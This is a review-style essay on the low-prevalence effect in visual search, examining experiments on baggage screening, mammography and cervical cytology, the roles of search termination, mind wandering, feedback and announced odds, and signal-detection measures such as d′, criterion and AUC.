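In other experiments, failures of identification seemed to matter much more. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of Perception in the Low-Prevalence Effect*, had people look for teddy bears and butterflies at the same time, with one common and the other rare. Half of all trials contained a target, so people had no reason to answer "absent" by habit. They still missed the rare target more often. They failed to report it even when they had looked straight at it in 12 to 34% of trials, depending on the condition. The effect also persisted when objects appeared in a rapid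 sequence that people could not cut short. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual failures in the selection and identification of low-prevalence targets*, likewise concluded that rarity mainly impaired identification when people searched for targets of differing frequency.

These findings can be reconciled by considering how often any target appears. If nine displays in ten contain no target, giving up early usually saves time and does no harm. If half of the displays contain a target and only one type of target is rare, people have less reason to give up early, so most of the remaining effect must come from how they look for and judge the rare type. The share of misses caused by search errors in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the share in another, and probably a worse guide to the share in a clinic. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation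 stream* (2025) cites estimates that 24 to 36% of missed targets in mammography come from failing to search the area containing the lesion. Radiologists reading mammograms look at only about half of an image before deciding that it contains no lesion, but they may be right to skip much of it, because they know where cancers tend to appear.

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have had little success. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, showed half the objects first and added the rest a second later, either in a separate area or mixed in with the first half. Neither arrangement helped people detect rare targets. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not looked at, and this did not help either.

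However, people don't necessarily miss the same target every time. In *Errors in visual search*, volunteers searched each display twice for a T among Ls. When the letters were clearly visible, missing a target the first time did not predict missing it again, so a second search could recover many of the misses. When the letters were faint, people tended to miss the same targets both times.

### Searches that nobody can end early

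If early stopping causes most of the extra misses, the effect should shrink in a search that people can't stop. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. Volunteers watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes, with new ones entering as others left. They pressed a key whenever they saw the target, a T for some and an L for others, among similar shapes, and could not answer "absent". Other volunteers searched 240 still displays, each shown for six seconds whatever they answered. The target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the still displays, and in the same shares of six-second periods in the moving version.

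The 193 people in this experiment found 43.5% of the rarer targets and 48.4% of the more common ones, averaged over still and moving displays. Calculated from the published averages, the gap was about four percentage points for still displays and six for moving ones. In a second experiment, 115 people looked for two letters at once, one of which appeared four times as often as the other. They found 36.8% of the rare letters and 41.4% of the common ones. As in the first experiment, there was no sign that movement changed the gap.

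Becker and colleagues explain this with a threshold that operates before a person examines an object. In a model that Marvin Chun and Jeremy Wolfe published in 1996, the visual system first roughly assesses the whole scene and gives each object a level of "activation" that depends on how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. People examine only objects whose activation exceeds a threshold. If rarity raises this threshold, people examine fewer objects, whether or not they can end the search. On moving displays, people found most of the targets near the upper middle of the screen, so they may have watched that region and selected from the objects drifting through it.

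The experiments are convincing evidence that rarity can cause misses even when a task has no trials for people to end. Baddeley and Colquhoun had already found evidence of this in 1969, using displays that changed automatically. But the claim that activation thresholds *rather than* quitting thresholds explain the effect needs better evidence. Becker and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not tell which objects people examined, and they acknowledge that some people may have "quit" by looking away from the screen.

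The comparison between still and moving displays was also imprecise. The published standard errors give a 95% margin of error of roughly eight percentage points on the difference between the two gaps, which is larger than either gap. If the effect was considerably smaller in moving displays, the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. People also saved no time by answering "absent" early on the still displays, because each one lasted six seconds anyway. They do save time in an ordinary search, so early stopping could have a larger effect there.

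The two explanations also overlap. In Chun and Wolfe's model, a person answers "absent" after examining and rejecting every object above the activation threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer objects to examine, so the search also ends sooner.

### Mind wandering

Long runs of target-free displays are boring, so people may miss rare targets because they are thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested this online with 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The volunteers looked for a T of a particular colour among L shapes for 1,420 trials. Targets appeared in 10% of trials for 27 of them and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the trials, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They received no feedback on their answers.

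People missed more targets when they reported mind wandering, and after trials with a target, the low-prevalence group reported it more often. To see whether this explained the low-prevalence effect, Dewis and colleagues compared six statistical models. For trials with a target, the best model included mind wandering but no effect of prevalence. By Bayes factor, the data were about 8 to 10 times more probable under this model than under the models that included both. A second measure, of how well each model would predict new data, barely distinguished it from the most complete model.

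The claim in the title requires that rarity increases mind wandering and that mind wandering increases misses. In the winning model, prevalence affects neither mind wandering nor accuracy, so the model lacks the first of these effects. It can still fit well because it gives each person a separate baseline for accuracy. Each volunteer saw only one prevalence, so these baselines can absorb much of the difference between the two groups without explaining it.

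In the most complete model, the direct effect of prevalence on accuracy is 0.58 in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), with an interval from 0.37 to 0.80. Lower prevalence raised the log odds of mind wandering by 0.44, a rise of at most 11 percentage points, and mind wandering lowered the log odds of finding a target by 0.72. Multiplying 0.11 by 0.72 gives a rough estimate of the indirect effect through mind wandering, about 0.08, which is far below the direct 0.58. The exact ratio depends on how Dewis and colleagues coded the variables, but the direct effect is larger under either of the usual codings.

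The response times also count against the title's claim. People took slightly longer to answer "absent" correctly when their minds wandered, whereas low prevalence made them answer faster. If rarity worked mainly by making people's minds wander, people should have answered more slowly when targets were rare.

The misses may also have influenced the reports of mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues withheld feedback so that people would not blame a known mistake on wandering thoughts, but Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers seemed to notice some of their misses without feedback. The low-prevalence group reported clearly more mind wandering only after trials that contained a target. Nobody could know in advance which trials those would be, so what happened during the trial may have influenced the answer. But the frequent questions may have kept people focused, in which case the experiment would underestimate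 how much their minds normally wander.

Dewis and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They think prevalence affects misses partly through mind wandering and partly directly, and they note that the best models usually did only slightly better than the others. Their data support the idea that mind wandering contributes to misses, but not the claim that it is the main cause.

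### Taking away the "absent" answer

If people miss rare targets because they settle for "absent" too readily, one remedy is to remove that answer. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues, Psychological Science, 2022) tested "similarity search", in which people identify the object most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target is present. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people showed a strong low-prevalence effect under ordinary instructions. With similarity search, Taylor and colleagues could not detect the effect in the same displays, and people needed no training to use the strategy.

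In an ordinary search, people can stop when they decide the display probably contains nothing. The similarity search instruction removes that option because they still have to compare the objects and choose one. It also removes the criterion for reporting a target, since the choice doesn't require a fixed amount of evidence. A weapon that looks only slightly suspicious is still the right choice if everything else in the bag looks less suspicious. These two changes may explain why similarity search worked when slowing people down did not.

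However, choosing the most suspicious object in a bag doesn't establish whether the bag contains a weapon. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 bags produce 10,000 chosen objects, of which at least 9,900 are harmless. A checker still has to accept or reject each one, and will also learn that weapons are rare. This second judgement should be easier in one respect, because the checker can't overlook the object, but the checker may still demand too much evidence before calling it a weapon.

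With similarity search, people also can't save time by dismissing an obviously harmless display. The method suits displays of separate objects better than mammograms, where a reader may first have to decide what counts as an object. If a bag contains two weapons, a single choice leaves one unreported. An airport or clinic would therefore need to test the whole procedure, including the second judgement, and measure the false alarms and extra time as well as the targets found.

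## How searchers learn that targets are rare: experience, instructions and feedback

A new baggage screener might hear in training that weapons are rare, or notice it after a few hundred bags. Screeners can also learn it from feedback that repeatedly confirms their "absent" answers. In most experiments on prevalence these sources agree, so the results can't show which of them people rely on. If people rely only on experience, a manager can't make them search harder by announcing that there is something to find. If they also rely on what they are told, they will search differently from usual when they know that a test contains a planted target.

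### Past experience and announced odds

In *The prevalence effect is determined by past experience, not future prospects*, Lau and Huang (2010) tested whether miss rates depend on how often people have seen targets or on how likely they are told a target is. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) describe the method in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*. Lau and Huang told people that one background colour meant a 50% chance of a target and another a 10% chance. This was true in some blocks of trials, but in others prevalence was the same whatever the colour. The colours affected how quickly people answered "absent", but miss rates followed the actual prevalence. In two more experiments the colours always indicated the true odds, yet miss rates still depended on how common targets were overall, not on the odds for the current trial.

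Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021), in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, suggest that people may not have believed the instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the answer times, because people who ignored the colours would have had no reason to answer faster or slower.

Ishibashi and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated luggage and 15 volunteers. A symbol before each bag indicated the chance that it contained a weapon. In one block, 20% of all bags contained a weapon, but the chance was 50% after one symbol and 6% after the other. The volunteers had to learn these chances, and later estimated them fairly well, at 46% and 13%. They gave up sooner on weapon-free bags after the 6% symbol. In a block where weapons were common, they searched longer after a 94% symbol than after a 50% one. The symbols did not reliably change the miss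 rate.

This last result is weaker than it looks, because each volunteer saw only about 12 weapons after the 6% symbol, so a single extra miss raised the miss rate by about eight percentage points. With only 15 people, a moderate effect on misses could easily have gone undetected. The search times are better evidence that announced odds don't replace experience. The 50% symbol was equally accurate in every block, yet people searched longer after it in the block where 80% of bags contained a weapon than in the block where 50% did. But the times in the 20% block did not differ reliably from those in either of the other blocks.

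Experience seems to change how people search only slowly. In another experiment, Ishibashi and colleagues gave volunteers no information about prevalence and had them search 300 bags each at 6%, 50% and 94%. Afterwards the volunteers accurately estimated these rates, at 7%, 55% and 92%. But the number of weapons in the last ten bags had no reliable effect on how long they searched the next one. In a larger data set, though, from 20 people who each searched 600 displays for a T among Ls, an unsuccessful search took about a tenth of a second longer when the previous ten displays had included seven targets rather than three.

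Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence smoothly and, from the lag in people's behaviour, estimated that people average over about four dozen trials. Ishibashi and colleagues think it more plausible that each trial most strongly influences the next few, and that its influence then fades. Either way, the history people draw on is short compared with the usual gap between real targets. At a prevalence of 0.5%, there is a 79% chance that 48 consecutive cases contain no target. If readers of screening mammograms estimated prevalence only from their last 48 cases, most of them would estimate zero most of the time.

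Recent trials can also influence people more than what they know in searches that don't involve rarity. Ishibashi and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Vera Maljkovic and Ken Nakayama, in which people looked for the one object whose colour differed from the rest. People were faster when the odd colour was the same as on the previous trial, but knowing for certain which colour came next did not help. Paquette and Schmidt (2026) report similar early results in *How Does Awareness Impact the Expression of the Expectancy Effect*. People who had got used to easy or difficult searches carried their habits over to a search of the other kind, even when a cue had warned them about the change.

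### When announcements do change the search

Announcements have more influence when searchers have little other information. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which two groups' instructions differed by one sentence. The experimenters told 39 students that each display would contain zero, one or two targets, and told 45 others that it would contain one or two. Every display contained at least one target, and both groups did the same task without feedback. When a display contained a single faint target, the first group found it 70% of the time and the second group 83%. When they missed it, the first group searched for an average of 9.4 seconds and the second for 13.7, close to the 15-second limit.

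The gap lasted through almost 300 displays. A student who thought some displays were empty could give up early, find nothing and take this as a sign that the display had been empty. The students who expected a target every time also clicked on harmless objects more often when the target was faint, so they may have accepted weaker evidence as well as searched longer. The experimenters tested the two groups one after the other instead of assigning students at random, but that seems unlikely to explain a four-second difference in when people gave up. The experiment is about as close as a laboratory task comes to telling an inspector that a flaw is definitely there.

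Van der Horst and colleagues found a smaller effect with euro banknotes. They showed 422 Dutch adults pictures of notes for one second each and announced that a third, half or two thirds of the next 24 would be counterfeit. The true share was always half. People caught more counterfeits when they expected more of them, but they also rejected more genuine notes. The announcement explained only about 1% of the variation in detection, and the shift in bias was not quite significant (p = 0.088). It was significant in a repeat with 66 students who could look for as long as they liked. The researchers measured bias by dividing the z value of the hit rate by that of the false-alarm rate. This ratio becomes unstable when false alarms are near 50%, so the change in counterfeits caught is easier to trust than the test of bias.

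These results need not contradict Lau and Huang. Their coloured backgrounds indicated odds that changed from trial to trial, whereas these announcements applied to a whole block or experiment. People in the banknote task also had little chance to discover that the announcement was false. Each block had only 24 notes, feedback came at the very end, and d′ was 0.39 in the main experiment, so people could hardly tell from their own answers how many counterfeits they had seen. An announcement probably matters most when the targets are too hard to see, or the task is too short, for experience to correct it.

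### What radiologists do when told to expect more disease

Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, summarizes two experiments in which Reed and colleagues varied only how many abnormal X-rays radiologists expected. In each, 22 radiologists with at least six years' experience read 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. Before a reading, the experimenters usually told them that 9, 15 or 22 of the 30 were abnormal. The radiologists spent about twice as long on a normal X-ray when they expected 22 abnormal ones as when they expected 9.

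| Announced share abnormal | Seconds per normal X-ray, by study | Fanshawe's estimate of the share searched, by study |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.3 and 8.5 | 56% and 45% |
| 50% | 14.9 and 14.5 | 81% and 77% |
| 73% | 17.1 and 18.3 | 93% and 97% |

The estimates in the last column come from a model of when a rational searcher should stop. Let π be the probability of a target before the search and p the share of possible locations already searched without finding one. A target remains undiscovered with probability π(1 − p), and there was never one with probability 1 − π. The probability that a target is present is therefore

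π(1 − p) / (1 − πp)

If a searcher expects 50% of images to contain a target, then after they search half of an image and find nothing, the probability that it contains one falls to one third. A searcher who stops when this probability reaches 5% would have to search 95% of the image if they expect targets in 50% of images, but only 53% if they expect them in 10%. Expecting fewer targets makes it reasonable to stop sooner, even for someone who never misjudges what a location contains.

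Fanshawe assumed that radiologists search at a steady rate and always stop when the probability of cancer falls to the same level. The viewing times at 30% and 50% prevalence then imply a stopping point of about 16% in one study and 19% in the other. With these values, the model predicts a viewing time at 73% prevalence of 17.1 seconds in the first study, which matches the radiologists' time, and 17.3 seconds in the second, where they took 18.3. The fit is good for such a simple model, but three averages per study are a weak test. The model would need a lower stopping point to describe breast screening, because a woman who attends has a probability of cancer far below 16% before anyone looks at her images, and a radiologist with that stopping point wouldn't search them at all.

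It is much less clear that the longer viewing helped. *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2016) reports that in earlier eye-tracking studies with chest X-rays, readers looked longer when they expected higher prevalence, but their accuracy did not differ. This is somewhat surprising, because *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of eye-tracking research on lung nodules, found that radiologists who covered more of the image tended to make more correct detections. Perhaps experienced readers check the most likely places first, so the extra time goes to places where lesions seldom appear. The measure of accuracy also matters, because a change in the criterion would not affect the area under the ROC curve.

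Less experienced readers may respond differently. Van der Horst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Nocum and colleagues in which instructions to expect more abnormal chest X-rays changed both how well readers told abnormal images from normal ones and how they searched. Van der Horst and colleagues call these readers doctors, although the study's title describes them as naïve observers. Reed's experiments show that experts adjust their effort to the abnormality rate they are told to expect. But half the images in those experiments were always abnormal, and the lowest announced rate was 30%, so the results don't show whether an announcement would make experts search harder through thousands of mostly normal screening images.

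### When rarity makes people less strict

Some experiments have found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In *prevalence-induced concept change*, which Levari and colleagues described in 2018, people widen a category as its members become rare. For example, people sorting dots that range from blue to purple start to call some purplish dots blue as blue dots become scarcer. In signal detection theory, this means their criterion for "blue" falls, whereas the criterion for reporting a target rises in a typical search for rare targets.

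When Levari and colleagues showed people one item at a time without feedback, people widened the category that had become rare. Lyu and colleagues (2021) also found this widening without feedback, but showed that feedback could reverse it, so that people narrowed the category instead. The likely reason, according to Caruso and colleagues, is that people who keep answering "no" may begin to doubt their idea of what counts as a target and relax it. Feedback removes that doubt by confirming that nearly all of those answers were right.

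This explanation works best for things without a clear boundary. A dot can be more or less blue, and a mole can look more or less suspicious, so a person has to decide where to draw the line. Nobody starts calling teddy bears weapons after a long run of harmless bags. Later experiments moved step by step from such judgements towards practical search tasks, and Caruso and colleagues summarize most of them:

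| Task | With feedback, when targets are rare | Without feedback, when targets are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting items into categories (Lyu and colleagues) | People become stricter | People become less strict |
| Judging skin lesions (Wolfe, 2022) | People become stricter | People become slightly less strict |
| Deciding whether two unfamiliar faces match (Papesh and colleagues) | The low-prevalence effect appears | It does not appear |
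| Spotting hazards on the road (Song and Wolfe) | The low-prevalence effect appears | It does not appear |
| Identifying cancerous blood cells (Lyu and colleagues, in a later study) | Novices and experts become stricter | No significant change in either group |

Feedback makes people stricter in every row of the table, but the effect of withholding it is less consistent. In the road and blood-cell tasks, people without feedback kept roughly the same criterion and did not widen the category. The blood-cell study is especially relevant to medicine because experts responded the same way as novices.

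*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, a conference report (Cox, 2026), extended the comparison to an ordinary search for a T among Ls. Volunteers searched one block with targets in 80% of displays and another with targets in 20%. With feedback after each trial, 106 people missed more targets and gave up sooner in the 20% block. Without feedback, 98 other people showed no reliable change in how many targets they missed or how soon they gave up, but they made more false alarms when targets were rarer. Cox reads this as concept change and suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets, so they accept weaker evidence.

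The false alarms don't fit that reading perfectly. If people had only become more willing to answer "present", they should also have found more of the targets. More false alarms with an unchanged miss rate would mean that d′ fell, unless the experiment was too small to detect a drop in misses. The two groups were also in separate experiments, and weapons and tumours are much rarer than 20%. The result is a good reason to compare feedback conditions directly at 1 or 2%, but it doesn't establish that people who search without feedback avoid the low-prevalence effect.

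Older experiments suggest that the effect doesn't always depend on feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their volunteers who had no key for correcting a response still missed far more of the tools when tools were rare. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the 2007 luggage search without feedback on each trial, and the effect was smaller but still present. Feedback therefore seems necessary for the effect in some judgements about ambiguous images, but in many searches it only makes the effect larger. The likely reason is that people can recognise a clear target without being told they were right. After a hundred displays, someone looking for hammers among toys and birds has a fair idea of how often hammers appear, but someone judging moles without feedback can't be sure how many were malignant.

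### Why feedback makes people stricter

*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) attributes the criterion shift to an "equalizing strategy", in which people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. When half the cases contain a target, this leads to a neutral criterion. When targets are rare, there are fewer chances to miss one than to raise a false alarm, so people can keep the two counts equal only by requiring stronger evidence before they report a target. A searcher with a d′ of 2 who did this would miss 16% of targets at 50% prevalence, 39% at 10% and 68% at 1%. An ideal observer with the same d′ who treats both errors as equally bad would miss 54% at 10% and 90% at 1%. The strategy would therefore also explain why people shift their criterion in the right direction but less than an ideal observer would.

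If this is how people set their criterion, they should relax it when they believe they are missing many targets. Schwark and colleagues tested this by telling people that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. The people told this found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result from a mammography task by Kunar and colleagues. Exaggerated reports of misses after each block of trials reversed the usual effect and made people too ready to report cancer.

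Feedback can also cancel what people have learned from a run of frequent targets. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues used bursts of frequent targets, which had a lasting effect only if people received feedback during the bursts and none in between. When feedback continued throughout, the bursts made little difference, presumably because people soon learned that targets had become rare again. Without feedback between bursts, they continued to act as though targets were common.

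The timing of feedback might matter too. Caruso and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that summaries given after a block of trials had no reliable effect, unlike feedback after each trial. They suggest that the low-prevalence effect may come from implicit learning, which delayed feedback disrupts, rather than a deliberate strategy. The evidence for this is still very limited, because all six of their estimates for block feedback came from a single publication. The explanation must also account for the exaggerated summaries in the mammography task, which came after each block and still changed people's criteria considerably.

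Laboratory tasks with constant feedback may well exaggerate the effect for a radiologist who gets no feedback for months. The effect in airport screening is harder to predict because the feedback is lopsided. A screener who sends a harmless bag for a hand search can find out within minutes that the alarm was false, but will probably never hear about a weapon that got through. Someone trying to balance the two kinds of error would then see only false alarms, and would have reason to become even more reluctant to raise an alarm. Experiments that compare full feedback with none don't test this situation, so they can't show whether the effect is smaller or larger at an airport than in the laboratory.

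### A separate expectation for each kind of target

People seem to learn how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often there is any target at all. In an experiment that van der Horst and colleagues describe, Godwin and colleagues alternated displays that nearly always contained a T with displays that hardly ever did. One group looked for a T of the same colour throughout, and the other looked for a different colour in each kind of display. Both groups missed more targets in the displays where a T was rare, so people could hold two expectations at once and switch between them. The effect was larger for the group whose rare target had its own colour, because they had seldom seen that target, while the other group had often seen theirs in the other displays.

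Players of the smartphone game Airport Scanner found only 27% of the rarest forbidden items, compared with 92% of the more common ones. Stephen Mitroff, who ran the study with Adam Biggs, told the Association for Psychological Science that players seemed to adjust their search to how often each item appeared and give low priority to those that rarely did.

*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, with an adjusted R² of 0.92. On a logarithmic curve, every halving of frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points, so a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers it as much as a drop from 2% to 1%. The pooled laboratory results fitted a straight line, but the experiments covered too narrow a range of frequencies to distinguish a line from a logarithmic curve. Only the game included items as rare as the targets in real screening.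 If its curve holds for professionals, a laboratory experiment at 2% prevalence would greatly underestimate how often they miss the rarest targets.

That is a big assumption. Mitroff and Biggs analysed about 200 million trials, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but more trials of the same kind can't correct for differences between the items. If the rare items were also harder to recognise, the curve would be steeper than rarity alone would make it. Mitroff said his group had replicated the finding several times as the data grew to about 1.5 billion trials, but a replication with the same items in the same game would have the same problem.

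Players may also have missed an ultra-rare item because they had never properly learned what it looked like. A casual player has few chances to learn to recognise an item that appears in one bag in a thousand, whereas a professional screener can study pictures of it in training. Players can also stop when they get bored, which screeners can't, and their misses don't let a real weapon onto a plane. The 27% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the figure for airport screeners.

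Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, and later Hout and colleagues, provided better evidence that rarity causes at least part of the gap. They deliberately produced the same pattern by mixing rare and common targets in one task. A searcher can therefore be good at finding familiar targets and still be badly prepared for an unusual one. For the same reason, practice with one kind of planted target may do little to help searchers find other kinds.

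## Radiologists and cytologists: tests compared with routine work

Radiologists with 20 years' experience have had far more practice than any student in a laboratory, and they know that a woman can die if they miss a cancer. Either the practice or that knowledge might protect them from the low-prevalence effect. To find out, researchers have to put known cancers among the radiologists' ordinary cases without them noticing.

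### Cancers slipped into a screening service

For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 100 mammograms to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital over nine months. The radiologists had 5 to 30 years' experience. Fifty of the mammograms showed a cancer, and fifty came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Each mammogram had a fictitious name and patient number, and only one radiologist read it. Some of the cancers were hard to see. Earlier readers had passed those images as normal a year or two before a later screening found the disease, and Birdwell could see the lesions only with hindsight.

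The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that any of them were out of place. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. Half of these cases contained a cancer, and the radiologists knew they were taking part in a study.

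| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows come from putting the rates into the standard formulas. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not.

The radiologists were more reluctant to report a cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory, as we would expect. They also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue in the clinic, but the evidence for this is weak. With 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, the 95% confidence interval for the clinic's d′ is about 0.83 to 1.90, which includes the laboratory value. Pooling readers' rates also lowers d′ if the readers use different criteria. The clinic figures pool 14 readers and the laboratory figures six, so pooling could have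 lowered one d′ more than the other.

The shift in the criterion was small compared with the change in prevalence. If prevalence drops from 50% to 1% and the costs of errors stay the same, an ideal observer with a d′ in this range raises c by about 3. The radiologists' c differed by only 0.44 between the two settings. Their clinical criterion would be ideal at 1% prevalence if a miss were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, while their laboratory criterion would be ideal at 50% if a miss were only 1.7 times as bad. The radiologists probably kept much of their clinical standard of evidence in the laboratory, even though half of the cases there contained cancer, rather than deciding that misses mattered so much less.

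### Rarity or the change of setting

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe would have preferred to compare two conditions that differed only in prevalence, but they explain that this was impossible. If they had added enough cancers to raise prevalence in the clinic to even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed immediately. Lowering prevalence to 1% in the laboratory would have required each radiologist to read thousands of normal mammograms. The clinic and the laboratory therefore differed in much more than prevalence.

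Using the same images in both places did remove one common confounder, differences in how severe the disease is. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) point out in *Systematic review* that clinics with more disease often see more severe disease too. Severe disease is easier to find, so radiologists at a referral hospital could have a higher hit rate than those at a screening centre even if rarity had no effect.

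Lack of motivation is an unlikely cause of the extra misses, because people should try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe add that any rival explanation has to account for radiologists missing more when they think they are doing their real job. This is a good argument against some explanations, but interruptions and tiredness could have this effect in a busy clinic. Working conditions alone can change how often radiologists call women back. The study's summary of earlier research by Boone and colleagues describes a screening service whose recall rate fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, with no significant change in cancers found, after it switched to reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches.

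A more serious problem is that a false alarm in the clinic sends a woman for more tests, whereas one in the laboratory harms nobody. Radiologists might therefore accept weaker evidence in the laboratory even if cancer were equally rare there. They would then miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms, as they would if cancer were more common, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe list the lack of consequences among its limitations. They suggest comparing cases added to screening with cases added to follow-up examinations, where cancer is much more common but the patients are still real.

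The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, so even in the clinic they knew about the study, but not which cases belonged to it. If this made them more careful with their ordinary work, the true gap between clinic and laboratory would be larger than 18 percentage points. A notice also reminded them of the study occasionally. They reported 35 of the planted cancers and 10 of the planted normal cases as abnormal, so if each of these reports triggered the notice, each radiologist saw it about three times on average.

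The readers' memory of the cases is a weaker objection. The six laboratory readers had seen some of the cases in the clinic, but they did not report remembering them, and excluding those cases hardly changed the results. Radiologists were never told which planted cancers they had missed, so remembering an image would not have revealed the mistake. Boone and colleagues also describe a study in which eight radiologists reread difficult mammograms 14 to 36 months after first interpreting them. Seven remembered none of the mammograms, and the eighth recognised one but interpreted it incorrectly.

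The clinic read each case only once, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. It missed 15 cancers, and at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of them. But even if each reader had only an even chance of spotting a cancer, at least one of the six would almost always find it. It is much more informative that all six found the same seven of the 15, because those images must have contained enough evidence for a typical expert. Oddly, these seven tended to be rated as more difficult. Six had a difficulty rating of 4 or 5, compared with three of the other eight, although the numbers are too small to make much of this.

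Rarity probably explains much of the gap, since the pattern matches experiments in which only prevalence changed, but the study doesn't prove that rarity explains all of it. Someone using a test to predict routine performance has less need to separate the causes, because an open laboratory test differs from a clinic in prevalence, consequences and working conditions at once. A hospital that relied on the laboratory result would have expected its radiologists to miss 12% of these cancers, when they were missing 30%.

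Wolfe later suggested that low prevalence might cause about half of all misses in breast screening. He noted that the 30% miss rate is at the upper end of the usual estimates for screening, 20 to 30%. His estimate of half depends on two assumptions, that rarity accounts for most of the gap between the clinic and the laboratory and that the planted cancers resemble the ones radiologists normally see. It is a reasonable guess, but it is based on 50 cancers at one hospital.

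If radiologists could behave in the clinic as they did in the laboratory, then among 10,000 women of whom 40 have cancer, they would find about seven more cancers but raise about 700 more false alarms, or nearly 100 for each extra cancer. These figures are only an illustration, because the false-alarm rates are imprecise. They do suggest that a hospital lowering the criterion to recover the missed cancers would need to plan for many more follow-up tests.

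### Cytologists and cervical smears

Experiments published in 2011 on cytologists who screen for cervical cancer come closer to isolating the effect of rarity, because the cytologists judged photographs both when abnormalities were common and when they were rare. Wolfe cites the experiments as evidence that the effect extends to experts outside radiology. Cytologists in Boston and South Wales judged photographs of cells, of which either 50% or only 2% or 5% were abnormal. The Boston group rated each photograph on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal, and the South Wales group also marked where the abnormality was.

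The Boston cytologists missed 17% of the abnormalities at the higher prevalence and 30% at the lower one. In South Wales, the miss rate rose from 27% to 42%. The two groups looked at different photographs, so we can't conclude that the Boston cytologists were better. If d′ stayed the same within each group, c rose by 0.43 in Boston and 0.41 in South Wales. Both are close to the radiologists' difference of 0.44, although that figure also takes false alarms into account.

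These results make it harder to attribute the mammography findings entirely to the clinical setting, since no patient's treatment depended on either condition. They are less informative about the size of the effect in routine work. A cytologist normally searches a smear of many thousands of cells and could overlook the abnormal ones altogether, whereas a photograph narrows the search. But cytologists might also take more care over a patient's smear than over a photograph in an experiment, because the result affects the patient.

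The effect could become more important in cervical screening as vaccination against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancers, makes serious abnormalities rarer. Cytologists might then miss a larger share of these abnormalities, but the total number missed could still be much lower because there would be far fewer to find.

### Why an unchanged AUC can hide more misses

David Gur and colleagues had 14 readers look for several kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays at five levels of prevalence, and reported in 2003 that the AUC did not change significantly. Each reader interpreted about 3,200 images in sessions spread over 18 months. But a shift in the readers' criterion would leave the AUC unchanged, so they could still have missed a larger share of abnormalities when disease was rare.

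In the mammography study, the criterion was −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic. A radiologist with a d′ of 1.6 would miss 14% of cancers with the laboratory criterion and 26% with the clinical one, but her AUC would be 0.87 with either. The shift in criterion could therefore account for most of the extra misses in the clinic, and comparing AUCs would not detect it.

To see whether readers had changed how they judged images even though the AUC stayed the same, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, went back to the readers' confidence ratings. A higher rating meant more confidence that the abnormality was present. These are the averages at the highest and lowest prevalence:

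| Abnormality | Prevalence | Average rating without it | Average rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule (a small rounded spot in the lung) | 21% | 15.4 | 52.6 |
| Nodule | 2% | 20.1 | 57.6 |
| Interstitial disease (scarring or inflammation of lung tissue) | 28% | 17.4 | 34.8 |
| Interstitial disease | 3% | 21.1 | 38.8 |
| Pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) | 21% | 4.7 | 59.8 |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 6.0 | 61.7 |

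When nodules became rare, ratings rose by about five points both for images with a nodule and for those without, so the gap between the averages stayed at about 37 points. Adding the same amount to every rating leaves their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but it changes how many images exceed a fixed rating, such as 50.

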